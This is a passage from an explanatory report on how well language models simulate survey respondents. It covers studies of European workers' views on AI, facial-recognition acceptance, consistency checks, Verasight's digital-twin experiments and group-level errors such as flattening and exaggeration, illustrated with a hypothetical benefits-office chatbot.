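Only Claude clearly beat the benchmark on general views and effects at work, and no model beat it on concrete uses. The benchmark is demanding in that it uses the real average, which someone has to run a survey to learn. Still, where a model failed to beat it, the 19 traits did not help enough to make up for the model's errors in level and spread. If Claude's answers on concrete uses were all 0.26 points higher, its error would fall from 0.44 to 0.37 and it would beat the benchmark. Claude's answers therefore partly distinguished more favourable workers from less favourable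 ones, although they were too low for nearly all workers.

The random forest did best on every index, but D'Ecclesiis and colleagues present it as a measure of how much can be learned from the traits, rather than as a competitor. This is fair to the language models, because a company that hasn't launched its product has no real answers to train a random forest on.

### Groups and countries

People who plan a launch often care more about groups than individuals. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues compared the real and simulated averages of age groups, education groups and countries. The models usually put age and education groups in the right order. For general views and effects at work, the correlation between real and simulated group averages was at least 0.97. For concrete uses, it ranged from 0.83 to 0.99 for age and from 0.91 to 0.95 for education. The education figures are less impressive than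 they look because, with only four groups, a correlation above 0.9 is almost guaranteed if favourability rises with education in both the real and simulated data.

The sizes of the differences were less accurate. The next table gives the between-group ratios for age and education, where 1 is a perfect match. The last two columns give the correlation between real and simulated averages for the 27 countries.

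| Model | Age ratio: general views | Age ratio: concrete uses | Education ratio: general views | Education ratio: concrete uses | Countries: general views | Countries: concrete uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1.29 | 0.61 | 1.06 | 1.33 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| GPT | 1.41 | 0.52 | 1.80 | 2.42 | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| Gemini | 1.56 | 0.57 | 1.49 | 2.00 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Grok | 2.08 | 0.52 | 3.36 | 2.82 | 0.58 | 0.19 |

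All four models exaggerated education differences on every index. For concrete uses, GPT would turn a real gap of 0.10 points between two education groups into one of about 0.24. The same models also exaggerated age differences in general views, but nearly halved them for concrete uses. A general tendency to stereotype therefore doesn't fully explain the errors, and no single correction would fix both age errors.

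The models differ most in their country results. On effects at work, the correlations ran from 0.40 for GPT to 0.63 for Claude. A company that used Claude to choose the countries most likely to accept AI in personnel management would do much better than chance, but a ranking from GPT or Grok would be nearly useless. Yet GPT had one of the smallest biases on concrete uses and the most realistic spread, so a good match for Europe as a whole is weak evidence of a good match for Portugal or Poland.

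D'Ecclesiis and colleagues also tested whether an analyst would reach the same conclusions about which traits matter from the simulated data as from the real data. They trained a statistical program to predict the answers from the traits, then removed one trait at a time and ranked the traits by how much worse the predictions got. They did this with the real answers and with each model's simulated answers. In every comparison, at least seven of the ten most important traits were the same, and the rank correlations ranged from 0.56 to 0.86. People's view of the European Union was the most important trait for predicting general views in the real data and in all four simulations.

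But the simulations ranked some traits differently from the real data. Of 18 traits, exposure to AI at work was the second most important for real people's general views, but only seventh to twelfth in the simulations. For concrete uses, it came first in the real data and between second and seventh in the simulations. Money troubles came last for general views in the real data, but sixth or seventh in all four simulations. The models seem to have relied on the plausible story that struggling people are wary of new technology, and to have given too little weight to first-hand experience. This error is worrying for anyone forecasting a launch, because a launch gives many people first-hand experience.

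D'Ecclesiis and colleagues are cautiously optimistic. They recommend simulated samples for exploratory work, questionnaire design and simulating scenarios, but ask for stronger evidence before anyone uses them to replace respondents or draw conclusions about a population. Their results support exploratory work and questionnaire design better than simulating scenarios. A researcher who wants to know which groups to look at will get sensible suggestions, but the models were weakest on concrete uses of AI, which is what a researcher would be asking about when simulating how workers would react to a specific change.

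The survey also has a limitation, which is that many of its questions ask about digital technologies "including" AI. Someone who is happy with a digital time sheet may have answered favourably without thinking of AI, while a model may focus on the term "AI". This difference could explain part of the bias.

### Facial recognition

*Evaluating Silicon Sampling* (Ma, 2025) shows what happens when models are given fewer traits than in the unusually rich Eurobarometer profiles, and what they gain from knowing how people already see a technology. Ma used a survey on facial recognition by Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel (2021), with 6,076 respondents in China, Germany, Britain and the United States. Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how much they accepted the technology in general, in public and in the private sphere. In February 2025, Ma had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 simulate each respondent's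 answers to these three questions, using three kinds of prompt.

One prompt gave only the person's age, gender, income, education, ethnic minority status, and whether they lived in a rural or urban area. Another instead described the person's experience and opinions of facial recognition, with sentences such as "You think that facial recognition technology increases efficiency." The third combined the two.

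Ma measured agreement with a statistic called quadratic weighted kappa, which compares the squared differences between real and simulated answers with those that would result from pairing the answers at random:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared difference between paired answers}}{\text{average squared difference under random pairing}}$$

Kappa is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a simulation that does no better than random pairing. Unlike correlation, it also falls when the simulation gets the level or spread wrong. In the example of the five residents, the compressed simulation has a correlation of 1. Its average squared error is 3, and random pairing would give 11, so its kappa is 1 − 3/11, or 0.73.

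The table gives the range of results across the three models and three questions.

| Information in the prompt | Average error (points on the 1-to-5 scale) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal traits | 0.90 to 1.73 | −0.02 to 0.06 |
| Experience and opinions of the technology | 0.75 to 1.12 | 0.25 to 0.42 |
| Both | 0.79 to 0.95 | 0.37 to 0.45 |

With personal traits alone, the models could barely distinguish people who accepted facial recognition from those who opposed it. The average error partly hides this, because a simulation that gives nearly everyone a moderate answer will rarely be far off. For general acceptance, when Ma added experience and opinions, GPT-4o's average error fell only from 0.90 to 0.83 points, while kappa rose from 0.04 to 0.43.

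Traits may still be useful despite these results. Neither Ma's list of traits nor the example prompt includes the respondent's country, so the models apparently could not distinguish a Chinese respondent from a German one. The European study included the country, and its questions covered trust in institutions and AI at work. Applying the kappa formula to its published errors, biases and spreads gives about 0.34 to 0.38 for general views, 0.28 to 0.34 for effects at work and 0.13 to 0.33 for concrete uses. The comparison is rough because the European study used newer models and averages of several questions, which are easier to predict than single answers. Still, it suggests that a well-chosen profile without any opinions about AI can predict general views nearly as well as Ma's prompts with opinions did.

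It is also unsurprising that opinions of facial recognition helped to predict acceptance of it. Someone who thinks the technology is efficient, useful at airports and more reliable than other methods will probably accept it. A simple statistical program could make the same prediction, but Ma did not run one for comparison. The transport surveys of Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl showed that a method that only matches the wording of answers can sometimes rival a language model.

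The benefits office's claimants have never used the chatbot, so they have no opinion of it yet. The office could ask them about its website and telephone line instead, but Ma's experiment does not show how much those answers would help. And if the office has to survey claimants about the chatbot's usefulness and reliability before it can simulate their acceptance, it might as well ask about acceptance in the same survey.

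Ma concludes that simulations can complement surveys at an early stage, provided that researchers check them against human answers. The conference abstract of *Evaluating Silicon Sampling* is more positive, describing the method as a potentially "viable and cost-effective alternative" to surveys. It relies on preliminary results comparing the overall percentages of people at each level of acceptance, an easier test than matching individuals. A company interested only in overall acceptance might reasonably prefer the easier test, but the kappa values don't show whether the simulation passed it.

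### Checks that need few human answers

Both studies needed thousands of human answers to reveal the models' errors, and no such answers exist before a launch. Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026) therefore looked for cheaper ways to detect a bad simulation in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* Their example is content moderation, where platforms use AI to help decide which posts human fact-checkers should see first. A platform might simulate men's and women's opinions about which false claims harm particular groups, to avoid exposing people to upsetting material. The study concerns an AI system that would rely on simulated opinions, and does not measure opinions about AI.

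The researchers collected 160 claims and about 1,600 human ratings, and tested nine models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5-mini. They first checked whether the simulated answers were logically consistent. Suppose the benefits office simulates approval of its chatbot and gets 38% for claimants, 63% for non-claimants and 70% for all adults. At least one of these numbers must be wrong, because the average for all adults must lie between those of the two groups.

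A stricter version of the check looks at several questions together. If the overall figure were 58%, it would imply that claimants make up 20% of adults:

$$0.2 \times 38 + 0.8 \times 63 = 58$$

Suppose that on another question, about recording chats, the simulation gives 30% for claimants, 50% for non-claimants and 34% overall. These figures are consistent with each other only if claimants make up 80% of adults, so the two sets of answers cannot describe the same county.

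Neumann and colleagues applied both versions to simulated men, women and "average" people, using claims about abortion, Black Americans, illegal immigration and LGBTQ issues. They tried 96 combinations of model, topic and prompt wording. The ratings of "average" people fell between those of men and women for 80% of claims, a plausible share, in only 12 combinations, and for 90% of claims in only two. In 19 combinations, some fixed mix of men and women could explain all the "average" ratings.

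The first of these results is partly a side effect of models simulating too little difference between men and women. If a model gives both sexes the same ratings apart from random variation, its rating for an "average person" will fall between the two only about a third of the time. Such a model will usually fail the check even if its simulation of the average person is coherent. A prompt for an "average person" may also lead a model to simulate a typical person instead of calculating the average of a population.

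The second check is whether differences between groups appear where people would expect them. Men and women should agree that the claim "A circle is round" is harmless, but differ in their ratings of claims about abortion. No model met both expectations. On a scale from 1 to 6, three versions of GPT-3.5 produced gaps of 0.36 to 0.72 points between men and women on obviously harmless claims. GPT-5-mini produced a gap of only 0.11 points on those claims, but no statistically reliable gap on abortion. A gap of 0.11 points would rarely affect a decision, but the missing gap on abortion could matter a good deal.

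Comparison with the human ratings confirmed the pattern. GPT-5-mini understated the gap between women and men by 1.89 points on abortion and by about a point on each of the other three divisive topics. GPT-4.1, GPT-4 and Llama 3 also understated all four gaps. The versions of GPT-3.5 tended to exaggerate differences on less divisive subjects such as entertainment. The European models exaggerated differences between education groups, the opposite of GPT-5-mini's error, so one cannot assume that newer models make everyone too similar.

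Neumann and colleagues then tried to fix one version of GPT-3.5 with human data. After they trained it further on average ratings for 40 claims, the model passed the second check on every topic they tested, but its score on the easier consistency check fell from 44% with ordinary prompts to 19%. Showing the model the human ratings of the most similar claims raised that score to 88%, but no fixed mix of men and women could explain the averages on any topic. A few human answers improved the simulated gap between the sexes but did not produce a coherent population.

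The benefits office could run the consistency checks in an afternoon, without any human answers. Failing them would be a good reason to distrust the simulation, but passing would prove little, because adding one point to every simulated answer leaves the relationship between the groups and the average unchanged. The four models in the European study could pass the checks and still greatly overstate workers' hostility to AI in personnel management.

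### A repeatable test on global opinion

The Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that collects public views on AI, wants models to be routinely tested against human answers. *The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework* (2025) proposes scoring models on how well they predict answers to the organisation's Global Dialogues, a series of online surveys and discussions about AI. Despite the framework's name, models predict the answers of groups rather than simulate individuals. This is a form of direct distribution prediction in which the model is also given the group's answers to earlier questions.

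In one example, the evaluators tell the model that 70% of young women in American cities find an emotional bond with a pet completely acceptable, and that 40% are neutral about emotional bonds with fictional characters. The model then predicts what share of the group would choose each answer when asked about emotional bonds with AI chatbots. The evaluators compare its predictions with the group's real answers. They also want to know whether a model improves when it is given more information about a group, and whether it is equally accurate for people in different parts of the world.

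The questions are better suited to studying public reaction than the Eurobarometer's, because they cover how people feel about the AI systems they use. According to Agnew, the organisation's research director, 56.6% of respondents trust AI chatbots but only 34.6% trust AI companies. A model that treats people as simply for or against AI would miss this difference. Answers also differed sharply between cultures. About 36% of respondents had felt at some point that an AI was conscious or truly understood them, but people in Arabic-speaking regions tended to reject the idea outright, while southern Europeans were more open to it.

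The announcement explains how to test models on opinions about AI but gives no scores for any model, and describes a public ranking as a future aim. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025) adds that the organisation has explained the framework in a series of posts instead of a single technical paper, and that there is no agreed standard for how accurate a model must be to count as "representative enough". The accuracy needed depends on the use, since an error of 10 points may be harmless in choosing a slogan but serious in deciding whether to close a telephone line.

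Small groups also make it hard to judge a model's predictions. A Global Dialogues survey that the Collective Intelligence Project published in May 2026 had 1,041 respondents in 64 countries, an average of 16 per country. Suppose ten of them are young women in American cities. If exactly half of all such women approve of something, the share among these ten will typically differ from 50% by about 16 percentage points. A model that correctly predicted 50% would then appear to be off by that much, and a less accurate model might score better by luck. Combining respondents into larger groups would reduce the problem but hide the local differences that the framework is supposed to test.

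When a language model is given a group's earlier answers, a high score doesn't by itself show that the model understands the group. Groups that accept bonds with pets and fictional characters may also be more accepting of bonds with chatbots, and a simple statistical program could use this pattern to predict their answers. The model would have to score higher than such a program, or at least higher than copying the group's answers to the most similar question. Like Ma's prompts, the method also requires that someone has already surveyed the group on related subjects.

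An important advantage of the framework is that the organisation, according to Agnew, consults the public every two months. Researchers could record the models' predictions before each new survey, when the models could not have seen the answers, and build up a record of real forecasts. The announcement describes a simpler procedure, in which researchers hide a question from the model and compare its prediction with answers people have already given.

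### From a survey to a launch

All of these tests share that limitation. Each one has models reproduce answers that researchers already have. The Eurobarometer dates from 2024, and Ma simulated a survey published about four years earlier. Some results may have been in the models' training text, although the large errors on concrete uses suggest that the models did not simply copy them.

The more serious gap is that the surveys measure opinion at a single point in time, and mostly about broad kinds of technology. When a product launches, people react to its particular price, maker and faults, and their opinions may change as they use it or read about it.

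In the European study, real workers were less favourable to concrete uses of AI than to AI in general, by 0.51 points. All four models predicted a drop but exaggerated it, with GPT at 0.76 points, Gemini at 0.83, Claude at 0.84 and Grok at 1.02. The two indices use different questions, so the gap between them doesn't show how opinion changes after an announcement. But if models exaggerate in the same way when a real product appears, a company could accurately simulate attitudes to AI before its launch and still predict a much larger backlash than it gets.

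## Replications of opinion polls on other subjects

Most of the polls researchers have tried to simulate are about subjects other than AI, such as politics, health, money and family life. They include enough questions to show which kinds the models get wrong. The Pew Research Center, whose polls served as the benchmark in several of the earlier tests, used digital twins to test whether AI-generated answers could duplicate the results of high-quality polls. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith and colleagues (2026) answer "Not Really". The twins represented public opinion poorly, and their errors were especially large for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

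The chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* adds that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. An error that makes opinion look nearly unanimous can mislead an official more than an ordinary error of the same size. Suppose 80% of the county's 100,000 adults want the benefits office to keep its telephone line, and a simulation puts the figure at 98%. The office would be right about the majority, but it would expect 2,000 people to disagree when 20,000 do.

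Pew's work depends on interviewing people, and Pew says in its report that it believes speaking to the public is essential to measuring opinion. It therefore has a stake in the result, but several academic teams with less at stake have found the same faults.

### Verasight's digital twins

Verasight, an American company, has published the most detailed figures on which poll questions simulations get wrong. It sells surveys of real people, so it would lose business if simulations worked. Its paper *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026) describes four experiments. In the last one, the company tried to build the strongest simulation it could.

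Morris and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the demographic traits and party of 1,500 real respondents and had it predict their answers to three questions. Its estimate of President Trump's approval was within about four points of the real figure, but it wrongly predicted that about 20% of the people who disapproved of Trump would approve of him. If 55% of the sample disapproved, those errors alone would raise his approval by 11 points, so errors in the other direction must have lowered it by at least 7 points.

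The third question asked whether to limit local zoning rules so that developers could build more homes, or leave the rules alone. The model put the wrong side in the lead, and almost none of its simulated respondents said "don't know".

For the last experiment, the company built a system with the codename THESEUS. It works in five steps:

1. Draw 1,000 adult citizens from anonymised census records, with their real age, sex, race, education, income and location.
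2. Add facts about each person's area, such as its median income and how it voted in 2020.
3. Predict each person's party, ideology, 2024 vote, view of their own finances and news habits, using statistical programs trained on about 15,000 Verasight interviews.
4. Give each profile to GPT-5.4 and ask how likely the person is to choose each answer to 16 questions.
5. Weight the results so that the sample matches the census and the political make-up of the real interviewees.

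Verasight calls the results digital twins, but each one combines a real person's census record with politics estimated by a program. The model had no access to the real answers to the 16 questions, which came from the same 15,000 interviewees.

Its error averaged 6.6 percentage points per answer option and was below 5.7 points on half of the questions. The table shows the questions for which Morris and colleagues highlight a figure.

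| Question | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Which party's candidate people would vote for in Congress | 1.8 |
| Approval of President Trump | 2.1 |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 8.8 |
| Federal deportation policy | 9.2 |
| Likelihood of voting for a third-party candidate for Congress | 10.1 |
| The federal budget | 11.0 |
| Awareness of recent events in Venezuela | 12.8 |

Even a real poll would miss by a little, because a different thousand people would give slightly different answers. If a share p of the population would choose an answer, the average miss in a random sample of n people is about

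$$0.8\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

This is 1.3 points with 1,000 people for an answer that half the population would give. Morris and colleagues estimated the same quantity by repeatedly drawing samples of 1,000 from their own interviews. THESEUS came close to that limit on the first two questions, a result they call "genuinely impressive". The error on Venezuela is about ten times as large.

Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the error only from 6.8 points to 6.7. If the error had been entirely due to chance, it would have fallen to about 2.2 points, because chance error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. The margin of error that pollsters usually report therefore doesn't show how accurate a simulation is. With 100,000 simulated people, it would be close to zero, but the real error would be about the same.

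Repeating the simulation is no better a check on its accuracy. Steffen Jahn and three colleagues ran the same survey on plant-based meat alternatives in three weekly waves, with human samples and with 21 synthetic datasets from ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. According to *Consistently Wrong* (2026), a post on the blog of their research network, CRC TRR 190, the simulations could reproduce their own earlier results surprisingly well but were not as good at reproducing people's answers.

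### What the human data contributed

The two best results of THESEUS depend a good deal on the 15,000 interviews. Morris and colleagues report that party, ideology and past vote account for more than 95% of the variance in presidential approval and in voting intentions for Congress. The system weighted its agents to match the real distribution of these traits. Trump's approval rating can be estimated fairly well from the number of people who voted for him, which the interviews supplied, and the knowledge that nearly all of them approve of him, which GPT-5.4 supplied.

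Those interviews would cost about $65,000 to $70,000 on Verasight's panel, or roughly $4.50 each. At that rate, asking 1,000 real people would cost about $4,500. Small orders usually cost more per person, and a company that already owns such data can reuse it for many questions. Still, a benefits office with one question would spend less on a poll than on building the strongest version of the simulation.

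Party also produced the largest group errors. The average error was 13.8 points among Democrats, 11.7 among Republicans and 10.4 among independents, because the system pulled each party's answers towards an even split. Such errors can cancel out in the national figure. For example, if 10% of Democrats and 88% of Republicans support a policy, and a simulation gives 24% and 76%, then with parties of equal size the real total is 49% and the simulated total is 50%.

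Pew found the opposite for demographic groups, with its twins exaggerating the differences between them. The way Verasight built its profiles may explain part of the contrast. It used separate programs to predict each agent's party, ideology and past vote, which could produce far more Trump-voting Democrats than exist.

Morris and colleagues attribute about 3.6 points of the total error to the predicted traits and the remaining 3.0 to the language model. That division is not very reliable. The 3.6 points measure how far the predicted traits missed the real national distributions, and the weighting in the fifth step should correct much of that. Average errors on different questions also can't simply be added, since one error can cancel another. Separating the two sources of error would require a run with each person's real party and vote.

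### Fifty-two questions on six topics

In an earlier experiment, Verasight used GPT-5.2 to simulate 2,000 respondents on 52 questions about health care, society, education, technology, life and politics. The average error across 305 answer options was 14.5 points, and errors were larger on the non-political questions than on the political ones.

An average per option makes the result look milder than it is. With about six options per question, the average option attracts only 17% of people, so a miss of 14.5 points is nearly as large as the typical answer itself. Expressed as the share of people assigned to the wrong answer, the average error is

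$$\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{305 \times 14.5}{52} \approx 42.5\%$$

This is in the same range as the 37% to 46% that Grief-Albert and colleagues measured with a different survey and different models, when they had tuned models answer Pew's economic questions as individual people.

Simulated respondents did so poorly on questions that allow several answers that Verasight left those questions out of its main analysis. Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* identifies options that more than 5% of people chose but fewer than 1% of simulated respondents did. "Which of these would worry you about the chatbot?" is a question of this kind, and the worries a company hasn't thought of are likely to be among the rarer answers.

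The studies differed in method as well as subject, so the gap between 14.5 and 6.6 points doesn't isolate the difference between politics and other subjects. THESEUS used a newer model, asked it for probabilities and had it reason about each person before answering. The reasoning step alone cut the error from about 8.0 to 6.7 points. There are no published results yet from running the stronger system on the 52 questions.

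### Old questions that models still get wrong

On questions that survey researchers have asked for decades, models often predict national averages well, but they are less reliable at predicting how opinions vary with people's traits. Researchers noticed this early, and it suggests that unfamiliarity with the questions is not the main problem.

In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), James Bisbee and four colleagues had ChatGPT play respondents to the American National Election Studies and rate how warmly they felt towards various social and political groups. The average ratings were close to the human ones. The researchers then ran regressions, which estimate how much an opinion differs with one trait, such as age, when the other traits stay the same. Of the coefficients, 48% differed significantly from those in the human data, and 32% of the ones that differed, or about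 15% of all the coefficients, had the wrong sign. A wrong sign could mean, for example, that older people appeared warmer towards a group when they are really cooler. In *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (2026), Shor, Kennedy and Austin remark that later work has generally cited this study as proof that models reproduce averages well.

Shor and colleagues widened the test to 18 models, from small ones that run on a local computer to large commercial ones. They used a broad set of policy issues from the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a major American academic survey, meant to cover issues that differ in prominence, popularity and how far they divide the parties. The models beat random guessing, and larger ones generally did better, but Shor and colleagues judged the errors too large for practical use by marketers or public officials. They also saw too little progress from older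 to newer models to expect further development to solve the problem.

The models relied heavily on party affiliation on every issue, and there was much less evidence that they used people's other characteristics accurately. This may explain why accuracy dropped sharply for uncommon combinations such as Black Republicans, whose views the party stereotype predicts poorly. Pollsters have trouble reaching such people, and advocates of simulation often say they are the group it would help most with.

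Shor and colleagues also cast doubt on the averages. They gave models the same facts about each respondent, in the same words, and found that changing only the order of the facts could move the estimate of national opinion by ten points or more. For the benefits office, a ten-point drop would turn 58% approval of the chatbot into 48%, and the office would have no way of knowing which order was right.

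In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) asked whether researchers can learn anything from a simulation that they could not learn from a much simpler method. They used 10 questions from the General Social Survey, which has tracked American attitudes since 1972, and 16 from the World Values Survey in 63 countries. Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 each predicted how a person with given demographics had answered.

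Chen and colleagues compared the language models with a lookup table, their simplest baseline. To predict the answer of a 30-year-old woman with a degree, the table finds real people with the same traits and returns their most common answer. The researchers also trained standard statistical programs on the same human data. On the American questions, the best language model only tied with the lookup table and did worse than the trained programs. On the world survey, every model was 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the lookup table. The models still did worse when given partial credit for near misses. When asked for probabilities, they gave people's real answers a lower probability than the lookup table did.

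Like the trained programs in the European study, the lookup table needs human answers to the question being studied. For predicting reactions to a new chatbot, a fairer comparison would be a table of answers to an older question, such as how the county's residents felt when the office moved its forms online. If a language model couldn't predict reactions better than that table, the office would have no reason to pay for it. Chen and colleagues didn't set out to test this, but their result makes it worth trying.

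The benchmark also measures how much people's traits explain. Among real Americans, political leaning accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks. In the simulated answers it accounted for up to 67%. The groups are not 45 times as far apart, however, because part of the rise comes from simulated members of a group agreeing with one another too much. The exact relation, for groups of the same sizes, is

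$$\text{between-group ratio} = \text{spread ratio} \times \sqrt{\frac{\text{share explained in simulation}}{\text{share explained among people}}}$$

The square root here is 6.7. If the simulated answers had half the human spread, the gap between groups would be about 3.3 times too large. That fits the finding that the models inflated gaps between market segments by a factor of two to four.

Chen and colleagues also examined how this error would affect a decision. If a team used the simulation to choose which segment of the public to target, it would pick the wrong one in 50% to 72% of cases. How bad this is depends on the number of segments. With four, a blind guess would be wrong 75% of the time, so being wrong half the time would still be an improvement. More seriously, in up to 41% of cases on the world survey, the simulation showed a split between segments that doesn't exist among real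 people. The more capable models exaggerated at least as much as the smallest one.

*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with an even simpler baseline, which gives every group the survey's overall average. On ten surveys from the United States and Canada, covering subjects from crime and health to technology use, the models predicted the answers of specific groups less accurately than the baseline. A model can do worse than this baseline and still predict the differences between groups correctly. Suppose a simulation puts approval of the chatbot at 53% among claimants and 78% among everyone else, when the true figures are 38% and 63%. It gets the 25-point gap right but is off by 15 points for both groups. Predicting the true overall average of 58% for each group gives errors of 20 and 5 points, which are smaller on average, but it predicts no gap at all.

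Ratto reports that, on single questions, models erased group differences in people's accounts of access to services and other lived experience, but exaggerated some differences by education, sex and race. The office could therefore expect a simulation to be weakest at showing whether some claimants find it harder than others to get help, a problem that a chatbot might make worse.

### Is a new AI product an unfamiliar question?

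No pollster has asked about a product that its maker hasn't announced. Since the Verasight experiments had their largest errors on newer and less prominent questions, it is reasonable to infer that a simulation of reactions to such a product will be off by ten points or more. However, the data behind this inference are more limited than the contrast between 1.8 and 12.8 points suggests.

Those two figures are the highest and lowest from only 16 questions. The larger one also comes from an unusual question, which asked whether people had heard of recent events in Venezuela. The events happened after the model was trained, so it had no information about them or how much coverage they received. A question about a new chatbot wouldn't have this problem, because the prompt can describe the chatbot and real respondents would have no more information about it than the model does. The questions about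 the budget and the zoning rules are closer parallels to the chatbot question, since they require people to weigh things they may never have thought about.

Nor are all the failures on new subjects. Americans have argued for years about deportation and about statehood for Washington, and pollsters have asked about both many times. THESEUS was still off by about nine points. Confidence in banks is an old question too. Even elections, which attract more polls than anything else, can go wrong, as when synthetic data missed the margins in 14 Senate races of 2026 by 8.3 points against 6.4 for polling averages, according to Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*

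Novelty seems to matter in its own right. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, took 30 moral scenarios from earlier research and changed their wording slightly. The models' ratings then resembled people's ratings significantly less, though the size of the drop varied by model. This is a cleaner comparison than Verasight's because the subject and type of question stay the same. A similar change in an AI survey would be to add "and can see your bank account" to the description of a chatbot, which would change many claimants' answers.

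Morris and colleagues offer an explanation that accounts for more of the evidence than novelty does. Their system worked when answers depended largely on a stable political identity, and failed when they depended on knowledge of the issue, recent news or unsettled preferences. The European survey of workers fits this pattern surprisingly well, even though it doesn't involve American parties. Most of the models came close to the average for general views of AI, which depended most on people's view of the European Union. But all were too negative about concrete uses, where exposure to AI at work mattered most. The parallel is only suggestive, because it comes from just two sets of questions that were worded differently.

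If the explanation is right, "AI deployment" is too broad a category for a single forecast of the error. If a president ordered chatbots installed in every federal office, many people would judge the order by what they think of the president, and a simulation that knows their party might predict the split quite well even though the order is new. Whether a claimant welcomes the county's chatbot depends instead on how long she has spent on hold, whether the office has ever lost her papers and how easily she types. A profile of her age, income and party contains little of this, so the errors of around ten points on Verasight's harder questions seem a better guide there than the two points on presidential approval. They are still a rough guide, because none of those questions concerned a product.

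The favourable consumer surveys mentioned earlier give some reason for more optimism, but only about rankings, because they measured correlation. A model could help a company choose between five chatbot designs even if it badly misjudged how many people would accept the chosen one.

People are also more likely to have no opinion on a new question, such as a chatbot they have just heard about, than on a familiar one, such as a sitting president. This matters even when a simulation gets the balance of opinion right. Suppose that 35% of the county supports the plan, 25% opposes it and 40% doesn't know. A simulation that, like Verasight's on zoning, produces no undecided people might report 58% in favour and 42% against. The ratio of supporters to opponents would be correct, but the simulation would have assigned the wrong answer to 40% of residents. More importantly, it would give the office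 the impression that opinion is already formed, when those residents are undecided and may form a view from their first conversation with the chatbot.

In the existing polls, error caused by a question's novelty is mixed with error from other sources. To separate them, researchers would have to compare old and new questions that are otherwise alike, with the same number of answer options, share of undecided people and dependence on party. They could record the simulation's answers to the new questions before putting those questions to real people. If the error were 6 points on old questions about public services and 10 on matching questions about chatbots that no one had yet used, unfamiliarity would add an estimated 4 points.

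## Errors about groups and about individuals

If a simulation estimates that 58% of people approve of the chatbot, the benefits office still has to find out who the other 42% are. A simulation can misrepresent groups in a population in at least four ways.

*Flattening* means that simulated members of a group answer too much alike. Suppose half of the county's claimants rate the chatbot 1 out of 10 and the other half rate it 7. If every simulated claimant answers 4, the simulation gets the group's average right but misses the disagreement within it.

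*Exaggeration* means that a simulation shows a larger gap between groups than really exists. If 38% of claimants and 63% of non-claimants approve, the real gap is 25 points. A simulation that gives 28% and 73% has a gap of 45 points, so its between-group ratio is 45/25, or 1.8.

*Misportrayal* means that simulated answers resemble what outsiders say about a group. Suppose 38% of claimants approve, non-claimants guess that 50% do, and the simulation gives 49%. The simulation has nearly matched the outsiders' guess but missed the claimants' real view by 11 points. Dong and colleagues found that non-claimants do overestimate claimants' acceptance of AI.

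A simulation has *uneven accuracy* when it predicts some groups worse than others. If it is off by 2 points for the 80,000 non-claimants and by 20 points for the 20,000 claimants, the average error per resident is 5.6 points, which is too high for non-claimants and far too low for claimants.

### Too alike within groups, too far apart between them

A simulation can both flatten disagreement within groups and exaggerate differences between them if the model simply gives each group's most common answer. Approval among claimants then falls from 38% to 0%, and among non-claimants it rises from 63% to 100%. Everyone now agrees with their own group, and the gap between the groups has grown from 25 points to 100. If real approval had been 55% and 70%, both groups would have gone to 100% and the gap would have disappeared. This may partly explain why GPT-5-mini understated differences between men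 and women in one of the earlier studies, while the models in the European survey exaggerated differences between education groups.

Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, give a short proof that this behaviour is the best way to guess individuals' answers. Let $p_i$ be the share of a group that holds opinion $i$, with $p_1$ the largest share, and let $q_i$ be the probability that the model gives that opinion. The chance that the model's answer matches that of a random member is

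$$\sum_i p_i q_i \le p_1$$

The model reaches this maximum by always giving the most common opinion. If it answers "oppose" for every claimant, it matches 62% of them, but if it answers "oppose" 62% of the time and "approve" 38% of the time at random, it matches only 53%.

The proof applies to a system that earns a reward for each match. It applies less well to the first round of a language model's training, which penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that followed. The expected penalty, $-\sum_i p_i \log q_i$, is smallest when the model's probabilities equal the real shares, so a model that ignored the 38% would do badly. The later tuning, which rewards preferred answers, is a more likely cause. That would agree with Grief-Albert and colleagues' finding that base models simulate individuals better than tuned models do.

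Li and colleagues found that language models gave more uniform answers within demographic subgroups than real people did. They divided about 6,500 respondents to the 2020 American National Election Studies into 395 subgroups by sex, race, education and religion, and had GPT-4 and three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 answer for each. On abortion, more than 95% of members gave the same answer in 40% of the real subgroups, compared with 80% of the subgroups simulated by GPT-4 and the largest Llama model. On unauthorised immigration, the real figure was 30%, while three of the four models were close to 100%. The difference is probably larger than these figures suggest, because some real subgroups contain so few people that they can be unanimous by chance.

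Li and colleagues also found that GPT-4's estimate of national opinion depended on how finely they divided the population. When they gave the model no traits, or up to three, its most common answer was that the law should always allow abortion. When they added religion and combined the subgroups in their real proportions, the most common answer became that the law should allow it only in cases such as rape or danger to the woman's life. Li and colleagues call this kind of contradiction a failure of structural consistency, and the consistency checks described earlier are meant to detect it. The benefits office could get contradictory results in the same way if it asked about "claimants" as a single group in one simulation and combined the answers for claimants of each age, sex and education level in another.

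Results on the immigration question looked more consistent, but mainly because the models gave nearly every subgroup the same answer. A simulation can therefore pass consistency checks because it leaves out differences between subgroups.

### Answers that follow the profile too closely

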